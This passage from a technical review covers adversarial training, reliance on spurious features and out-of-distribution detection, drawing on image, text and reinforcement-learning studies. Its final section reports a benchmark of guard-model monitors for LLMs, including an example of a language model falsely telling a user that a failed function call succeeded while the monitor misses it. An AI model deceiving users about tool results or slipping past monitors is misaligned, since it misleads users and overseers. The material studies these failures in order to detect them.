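| Features used | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, spurious feature three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both equally | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.67 |
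| Spurious only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget, an attacker must divide it between the features, so a classifier that uses both is harder to attack. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so spreading the weight does not make the classifier harder to attack. But if the spurious feature is larger, the classifier needs only a small weight on it, and a perturbation of the same size has less effect. Training against attacks on a faint feather texture can therefore move weight from the texture to the lake.

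The theorem gives only the formula for the loss, so Moayeri and colleagues solved it numerically for five features, two of them core, to find how the attack norm and the scale of the features affect reliance on spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the share of the squared weights on spurious features rose with the attack budget. Under ℓ∞ attacks, this happened only when they scaled up the spurious features. When they altered the correlations in the test data, models that used all the features were more vulnerable than models that used only the core ones.

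### Tests on trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues also tested 20 ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks at five budgets each. One test uses ImageNet-9, a dataset of objects from nine broad classes pasted onto new backgrounds. The background gap is accuracy with backgrounds from the same class minus accuracy with random backgrounds.

Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger gap than ordinary networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did, as one would expect if ℓ∞ training had no consistent effect. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when random backgrounds replaced matching ones, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

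Moayeri and colleagues kept the ImageNet features of each network fixed and trained only a final linear layer on Waterbirds, without attacks. They then compared accuracy on birds with usual and unusual backgrounds. The gap was larger than for ordinary networks in all ten networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 attacks and in six of the ten trained with ℓ∞ attacks. This shows that robust ImageNet features make it easier to rely on the background, perhaps because they have lost some detail about the birds. The test doesn't show what adversarial training on Waterbirds itself would do.

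Two further tests support the same conclusion for ℓ2 training. As the ℓ2 training budget grew, noise on the background did more damage relative to noise on the object. For ℓ∞ networks, this held on the ten-class dataset RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that distinguishing 1,000 similar classes involves smaller spurious features, which an ℓ∞ attack can reverse more easily.

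The other test compares two kinds of distribution shift. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and similar corruptions to the whole image, while ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual places and positions. On ImageNet-C, robust networks kept about the same fraction of their ImageNet accuracy as ordinary networks did, but on ObjectNet they kept a smaller fraction. This is weaker evidence about backgrounds, because ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and the object's rotation.

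Finally, they added a spurious feature to CIFAR-10 by tinting most images slightly red in five classes and slightly green in the other five. A stronger correlation between tint and class raised accuracy under attack, as long as the test images kept the same correlation. Because a spurious feature can make a classifier harder to attack, resistance to attack is poor evidence that a classifier ignores such features.

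### When perturbations reduce spurious reliance

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) looked for conditions under which adversarial training helps generalisation. In their model, a core attribute always equals the label, and a spurious attribute equals it with probability ζ. Each attribute produces a normally distributed feature with covariance Σ and a mean of +μ or −μ, depending on the attribute's value. The feature's separability, m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, measures how easily a classifier can tell those two values apart.

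Because adversarial training changes the classifier and the perturbations together, they analyse a simpler procedure:

1. Fit the best linear classifier to the clean training data.
2. Perturb every training example once against that classifier.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to the perturbed data.
4. Compare the two classifiers on test data with no spurious correlation.

Both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations lowered test accuracy when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature. ℓ∞ perturbations could raise accuracy when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to separate. ℓ2 perturbations gave no consistent improvement.

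A calculation with two one-dimensional features helps explain the pattern. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 shifts both features by 0.1 against the label. Within each class, the spurious feature averages (2ζ − 1)μ, because the minority examples partly offset the majority examples.

| ζ | Core μ | Spurious μ | Core average, before → after | Spurious average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.1 |
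| 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 → 1.9 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 1.8 → 1.7 |

In the top two rows, the spurious feature loses a larger share of its average than the core feature, so a new classifier would tend to rely on it less. In the bottom row, the core feature loses the larger share. An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight in the classifier, so it changes the core feature most when the classifier already gives that feature the most weight. With the values in the top row and an ℓ2 budget of 0.14, the core average falls by about 14% and the spurious average by only about 7%.

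Wang, Pan and Wang confirmed the pattern in simulations, including some with standard adversarial training, where the perturbations change at every step. All the experiments used linear classifiers and synthetic data with two features. The researchers used synthetic data because separability is hard to measure or adjust in real images. For the same reason, a developer can't easily tell which row of the table applies to a given real dataset.

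The results of Wang, Pan and Wang are compatible with those of Moayeri and colleagues. Both analyses find that ℓ2 attacks tend to increase spurious reliance, and that ℓ∞ attacks do so when the spurious feature is the stronger one. In Wang, Pan and Wang's main calculations, every feature has the same variance, so a more separable feature is also a larger one. They add the finding that ℓ∞ perturbations can improve generalisation, not just leave it unchanged.

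### From generalisation to detection

Even if adversarial training reduced spurious reliance, detection would not necessarily improve. For example, suppose ℓ2 adversarial training of the two-feature classifier, logit = 1 · bird + 2 · background, keeps the logits of the training images at 3 and −3 but divides the weight between the features so that an attack moves the logit as little as possible. The weights below use the original units, in which 1 is the normal amount of bird or water.

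| Training | Weights: bird, background | Empty water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 1, 2 | waterbird, 0.88 | landbird, 0.73 |
| Adversarial, features equally large | 1.5, 1.5 | waterbird, 0.82 | undecided, 0.50 |
| Adversarial, background three times as large | 0.3, 2.7 | waterbird, 0.94 | landbird, 0.92 |

When the features are equally large, their weights become equal, as in the earlier example of outlier exposure on birds with a changed background. Generalisation improves, but a detector that accepts the bird on land still accepts the empty water. When the background is larger, as in a photo mostly filled by a lake, the classifier confidently mislabels the bird, and the empty water scores almost as high as a training image.

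### Detection after adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, measured how adversarial training affects detection of unmodified OOD images. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD attacks, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each cell gives FPR95 before and after adversarial training.

| OOD test set | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Outlier exposure |
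|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28.2% → 77.9% | 8.9% → 9.4% | 18.5% → 71.9% |
| VOC12 (photos of objects) | 17.8% → 65.3% | 10.8% → 63.5% | 23.4% → 68.7% |
| ImageNet | 24.7% → 72.8% | 7.3% → 46.0% | 31.1% → 68.6% |
| Internet photos | 30.3% → 70.9% | 76.5% → 73.1% | 24.6% → 57.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 13.3% → 99.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 93.7% |

Adversarial training made detection much worse in most cases. Song and colleagues attribute this to a loss of information in the features. In two-dimensional plots, the features of CIFAR-10 and OOD images were clearly separate in the ordinary network but overlapped considerably in the robust one. Such plots can distort distances, but the higher FPR95 supports the same conclusion.

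Backgrounds are probably not the whole reason, because ODIN's FPR95 on Gaussian noise rose from 13.3% to 99.9%, and the noise contains no familiar background. The Mahalanobis distance still rejected all the noise, so the robust network's features kept enough information to detect it, but this information was missing from ODIN's confidence score.

Adversarial training did help against deliberate attacks. When an attacker perturbed the ImageNet photos to pass the detector and receive a chosen label, ODIN accepted 100% of them with the ordinary network and 49.2% with the robust one. With the robust network, however, ODIN accepted 72.8% of the unmodified photos, so 49.2% is not a worst case for the detector. The perturbed photos probably passed less often because the attack also tried to force a particular label.

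*HALO* (2025) argues more generally that adversarial training of the classifier does not make a detector robust to attack. It illustrates this with two-dimensional data for which a perfectly robust classifier and detector exist, and concludes that training must include attacks on both ID images and outliers. ATOM's failure on perturbed ID images is consistent with this conclusion.

### Weak and strong adversarial training on ImageNet

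Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, tested eight ResNet-50s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different ℓ2 budgets. Training with small budgets changed detection only slightly, but training with larger ones made it much worse. With a budget of 1, the error rate of maximum softmax probability was 15.32 points higher than with ordinary training.

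Zhu and colleagues argue that a detector should reject any image that the classifier would mislabel, including images of trained classes. Their error rate, which differs from FPR95, is the share of images in a test set that the detector handles wrongly, either by rejecting one that the classifier labels correctly or by accepting one that it mislabels. They set the threshold to accept 99% of the correctly classified training images. They average the error rate over eight test sets, four with unknown classes and four with ordinary or altered images of ImageNet classes.

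The measure combines detection with classification accuracy. If a detector accepts every image in a test set of known classes and the classifier's accuracy falls from 76% to 60%, the error rate rises from 24% to 40%, even though the detector behaves as before. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, so this effect could account for some of the 15.32-point increase.

Lower accuracy probably does not fully explain why adversarially trained models are worse at detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares many ways of training a classifier and measures detection with FPR95. Among the adversarially trained models, those with lower accuracy had clearly higher FPR95, meaning worse detection. Across all the training methods, accuracy and FPR95 were almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.04). The comparison can't show whether lower accuracy itself harms detection or whether stronger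 attacks during training cause both.

If adversarial training leaves a classifier less certain about many ID images, the threshold has to drop to keep accepting 95% of them, and more OOD images then pass. This would happen even if the classifier relied on the background no more than before.

### What could reconcile the results

Much of the apparent disagreement between the results of weak and strong adversarial training comes from the size of the perturbation budget. An ℓ2 budget of 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by about 0.7 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Song and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 steps per value, so the much worse detection in their experiments is unsurprising. Zhu and colleagues' weakest budgets may have been too small to change the features that detectors use.

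The norm seems to matter more for generalisation than for detection. ℓ2 training increased reliance on backgrounds more consistently than ℓ∞ training, yet Song and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training severely worsened detection. This suggests that the worse detection has causes other than reliance on backgrounds, although the experiments also differ in their datasets and networks.

The effect of adversarial training also depends on the detection score. Song and colleagues found that it barely affected detection with the Mahalanobis distance on handwritten digits but made it much worse on photos of objects. PRO did well on one robust CIFAR-10 classifier, but Chen and colleagues chose their networks mainly for accuracy on corrupted images, so this result doesn't contradict the poor results after standard adversarial training.

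None of these detection experiments used spurious OOD inputs. The closest evidence is from Spurious ImageNet, where the robust network of Neuhaus and colleagues had a lower AUROC than the ordinary ones. This agrees with the finding that ℓ2 training increases reliance on backgrounds. But the robust network was also much less accurate on ImageNet. They had also used it to find the photos, which probably made the test harder for it than for the others.

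Waterbirds would allow a fairer test. Researchers could adversarially train whole networks on it, with both norms and several perturbation budgets, and measure accuracy on birds with unusual backgrounds and FPR95 on empty scenes. As controls, they would need ordinary networks of the same accuracy, which they could get by, for instance, stopping training early. If the robust networks had a higher FPR95 than the controls on empty scenes but not on house numbers, spurious reliance would be the likely cause. If their FPR95 was higher on both, a general loss of information would be the better explanation.

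## Text classifiers and agents: evidence from outside image recognition

Image attacks change pixel values slightly, which has no direct equivalent in text. A network turns each word into a list of numbers, so one can compute a gradient for those numbers, but a small step along it usually produces a list that matches no word. An attack on text therefore has to work with whole words, for example by swapping, deleting or selecting them.

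Agents, which take a series of actions, raise a different problem because their spurious feature may be a goal. If the reward was always in the same place during training, the agent may have learned to go to that place instead of looking for the reward. Later, each observation may look almost ordinary even while the agent pursues the wrong goal.

The work below covers attacks on text classifiers and, separately, OOD detection for agents and language models. None of it trains an OOD detector on adversarial examples to remove spurious cues.

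### How two networks can invent a cue

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, study text classifiers that show which words they used (this is a different Liu from the one behind the energy score). A generator network selects a small part of a review, and a predictor network classifies the review from those words alone. The generator outputs a mask M of zeros and ones, one per word, and the predictor receives

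Z = M ⊙ X

where X is the review. The two networks train together to make accurate predictions, with penalties that keep the selection short and favour unbroken phrases. The mask is discrete, so training uses Gumbel-softmax, a way of sampling yes-or-no choices that still lets gradients pass through.

Because the generator reads the whole review, it can pass the label to the predictor through a meaningless token. Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain a full stop. If the generator selects the full stop from 90 of the positive reviews and 10 of the negative ones, 90% of the full stops that the predictor receives come from positive reviews. In the original data, the token t is independent of the label Y, so P(Y | t) = P(Y), but the generator g makes P(Y = 1 | Z = t, g) larger than P(Y = 1). In an example that Liu and colleagues admit is cherry-picked, a trained generator selected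 only a full stop from a beer review, and the predictor correctly labelled the review positive.

This cue is not correlated with the label in the training data, unlike the water behind waterbirds. Earlier researchers had removed the known spurious correlations from the version of the beer reviews that Liu and colleagues used.

Their first experiment is weak evidence that this happens in practice. They trained a generator only to keep its selections short and unbroken, and a predictor still reached about 95% accuracy on the selected words. A predictor trained on full reviews scored about 58% on the same selections, so the selected words apparently carried little sentiment. But the first predictor did not generalise well to new reviews, so it may have memorised the training reviews. The second was not trained on fragments, which could also have lowered its score.

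### The attack and the correction

A better test uses a third network, the attacker. It selects words from a review so that the predictor gives the wrong label:

min_{θ_a} H( 1 − Y, f_p(f_a(X)) )

Here H is the cross-entropy, f_a(X) is the attacker's selection and f_p is the predictor. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker only has to select a full stop from a negative review.

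The attack works only if the cue also occurs in texts of the opposite class. Liu and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible attacker can then always reverse the association by selecting the token mainly from negative reviews. An attacker cannot do this with a phrase that occurs only in positive reviews, so the attack does not affect genuine opinions that appear in one class only, but it would also miss spurious cues that do. Reweighting has a similar limit on Waterbirds.

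The correction trains the predictor to be uncertain about whatever the attacker selects, Z_A:

min_{θ_p} H( [0.5, 0.5], f_p(Z_A) )

This is the outlier exposure loss for two classes, with the attacker's selection in place of an outlier. Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks.

A negative review can contain some praise, so the attacker will sometimes select a genuine opinion. Liu and colleagues calculate what happens if the generator selects a positive phrase from a share P₁ of positive reviews and the attacker selects it from a share P₂ of negative ones. The predictor's confidence that the phrase is positive settles at

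1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

This is at least 0.75 whenever P₁ ≥ P₂, so the correction does not stop the predictor from using real opinions.

However, the same formula applies to the full stop. If P₁ and P₂ are both 1, the predictor still classifies it as positive with a confidence of 0.75, compared with 0.94 for a real opinion with P₁ = 0.8 and P₂ = 0.1. The correction therefore seems to work by making the meaningless full stop less useful than the opinion, so the generator does better by selecting the opinion instead.

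### Results on reviews

Liu and colleagues measured how well the generator's selections matched the words people had marked as reasons for the label. The F1 score combines the share of selected words that people had marked and the share of marked words that the generator selected. The table gives results for selections of about 10% of the text.

| Reviews | F1, before → after correction | Accuracy, before → after correction |
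|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 → 57.8 | 79.7% → 82.8% |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 → 66.6 | 82.9% → 86.3% |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 → 62.0 | 84.7% → 86.6% |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 → 51.7 | 97.5% → 97.5% |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 → 47.1 | 97.5% → 97.0% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 → 36.4 | 96.0% → 96.5% |

The largest improvement was on hotel service, where F1 rose by 13.6 points even though accuracy fell slightly. Adding the correction to a stronger method, in which the generator and predictor share an encoder, raised F1 by 0.2 to 6.9 points.

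All the text experiments used one random seed, so the smaller differences are uncertain. But F1 improved over the standard method in all 12 comparisons, so the overall result is unlikely to be due to chance.

On the beer reviews, the attacker succeeded very often against the uncorrected predictor and about half the time against the corrected one. After correction, the networks had probably stopped relying on most tokens like full stops, because a predictor that still gave full stops a confidence of 0.75 would remain easy to fool.

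This is fairly good evidence that an attack can expose a cue that is not part of the class. The two-feature classifier's problem of units also doesn't arise here, because the attacker includes or leaves out whole words instead of changing a feature slightly. But the attack can also find genuine opinions, so a successful attack doesn't prove that a cue is spurious. To measure the attacker's contribution, one could train the predictor to be uncertain about randomly selected words instead.

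Liu and colleagues did not test OOD detection. They could test it by giving the corrected predictor texts that express no opinion about beer but contain the tokens it relied on before the correction, and measuring how often a detector accepts these texts as in-distribution.

### UNMASK: checking shortcuts without an attack

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, look for cues that correlate with the label in the training data. Their main dataset, MNLI, contains sentence pairs, and the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86, but this doesn't show that a classifier uses the word.

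The method has five steps:

1. Show a language model training examples without their labels, and ask it for surface patterns written as short pieces of code that return true or false.
2. Keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
3. Take examples that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one it usually accompanies. Keep the pattern if the classifier predicts the usual label more often on these than on examples without the pattern.
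4. Have a language model edit the pattern out while preserving the relationship between the sentences, and have a second model check the edit.
5. Measure how much the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

In UNMASK, a language model writes each edit to remove a named pattern. Unlike an adversarial attack, it does not follow the classifier's gradient or search for the edit that changes the output most. The average change in output is therefore closer to a measure of the classifier's reliance on the pattern than the change from an attack would be.

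On MNLI, the edits confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT, a widely used language network, and six for the related network RoBERTa. BERT relied on patterns associated with contradiction that did not affect RoBERTa, although both were trained on the same data. For sentiment classifiers, the method found correlated patterns, but the classifiers used none of them, and correcting for them did not help.

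Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to form balanced groups of training examples and reduce the bias. This raised accuracy by up to 12.58 points on HANS, a test set designed so that shortcuts such as word overlap between the two sentences fail. On a dataset of toxic comments, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 70.1%, the same as with groups based on human labels.

The causal check may attribute part of one pattern's effect to another, because when several patterns occur in one example, the language model by default removes them all in one edit. A stricter test on the toxic comments removed one pattern at a time. The method also can't find a cue that the language model doesn't propose. It measures classification and doesn't test whether a detector rejects OOD texts.

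### When the spurious feature is a goal

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent jumps over walls and gaps to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers move the coin, the agent still heads for the right-hand wall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes the problem to underspecification, since the training reward fits both reaching the coin and reaching the wall. The coin is the core feature and the wall is the spurious one, so a wall without a coin resembles a photo of empty water.

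Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, reports a test of whether OOD detectors flag the change. The test comes from *Getting by goal misgeneralization with a little help from an expert*, by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), which was under submission and available only on request when Plaut wrote.

An agent that collected the coin in about 95% of training levels was then given levels with the coin in random places. At each time step, a detector decided whether the agent should ask a mentor for help. Once it asked, the mentor played the rest of the level. Varying the detector's threshold made it possible to compare the average reward of different methods at the same rate of asking. The baseline asked at random at the start of a level.

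The more sophisticated detectors did not beat this baseline. One was an ensemble, which measures disagreement between several networks. Others used Deep SVDD, which learns to place training observations inside a tight ball and scores new ones by their distance from its centre.

The two best methods were simple. With MaxProb, the agent asks for help when its most likely action has a low probability, much like maximum softmax probability for images. With the heuristic, the agent asks with a fixed probability at every time step, whatever it sees. If that probability is 1%, for example, an agent that finds the coin after 50 steps has about a 39% chance of having asked, while one still playing after 500 steps has almost certainly asked. So the agent gets more help on levels where it is stuck.

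Plaut says that all the methods had moderate success at best, and that the heuristic works only because going to the wrong place is harmless in CoinRun. If touching the wall killed the agent, a request for help after a long delay would come too late.

### Why the detectors missed the coin

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier version of the experiment on 1,000 levels in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. In that version, the mentor chose only one action before returning control to the agent. Asking the mentor for help at random on each time step, the same rule as the later heuristic, did much better than MaxProb and similar scores, and about as well as Deep SVDD on the agent's internal features.

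MaxProb probably did better in the later study because the mentor kept control after the agent asked for help. In the earlier study, the mentor took only a single action, and the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall, where one action is of little use. A mentor who keeps control can go back for the coin.

In training, the level ended when the agent reached the wall. It may therefore have been uncertain there simply because standing at the wall was unfamiliar, not because it noticed the missing coin.

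Trinh and colleagues also trained two networks on levels with the coin moved, to learn the best times to request help. This training would be impossible in real use, but it shows what information was available. The network given the game's images requested help on 11.4% of time steps with the coin present and on none without it. The network given only the agent's internal features requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, and tended to do so near ledges.

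Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. If so, a detector that uses those features could not detect that the coin had moved. Deep SVDD on the raw images avoids this problem but barely improved on MaxProb, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. The failure on Waterbirds is different because a network can represent the bird, but the detector still accepts a scene without one.

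None of these detectors was trained on adversarial examples. A search for small image changes that alter the agent's actions might not find the coin anyway if the agent ignores it.

### OOD detectors for language-model safety

Detectors gave a modest benefit in a recent test on language models. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models, which read a conversation and flag unsafe behaviour. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data, including extreme flattery and deception about tool use, and then tested whether the guard models caught them.

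A guard model alone caught an average of 39% of these failures. Adding two OOD scores raised this to 45%, at a low rate of false alarms on safe, familiar conversations. The scores were the Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Adding them helped more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters.

In one of the paper's examples, a guard model relies on something like a spurious feature. Function calls, which let a language model operate other software, always succeed in the training data and are labeled "safe". In the test, a call fails and the language model tells the user that the call worked. The guard model accepts the conversation because it learned to treat function calls as safe, while the OOD detector flags the unfamiliar error.

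The benchmark does not vary how strongly such cues correlate with the label, so it can't show how much of the six-point gain comes from detecting them. Feng and colleagues trained their detectors without any outliers, including adversarial ones.
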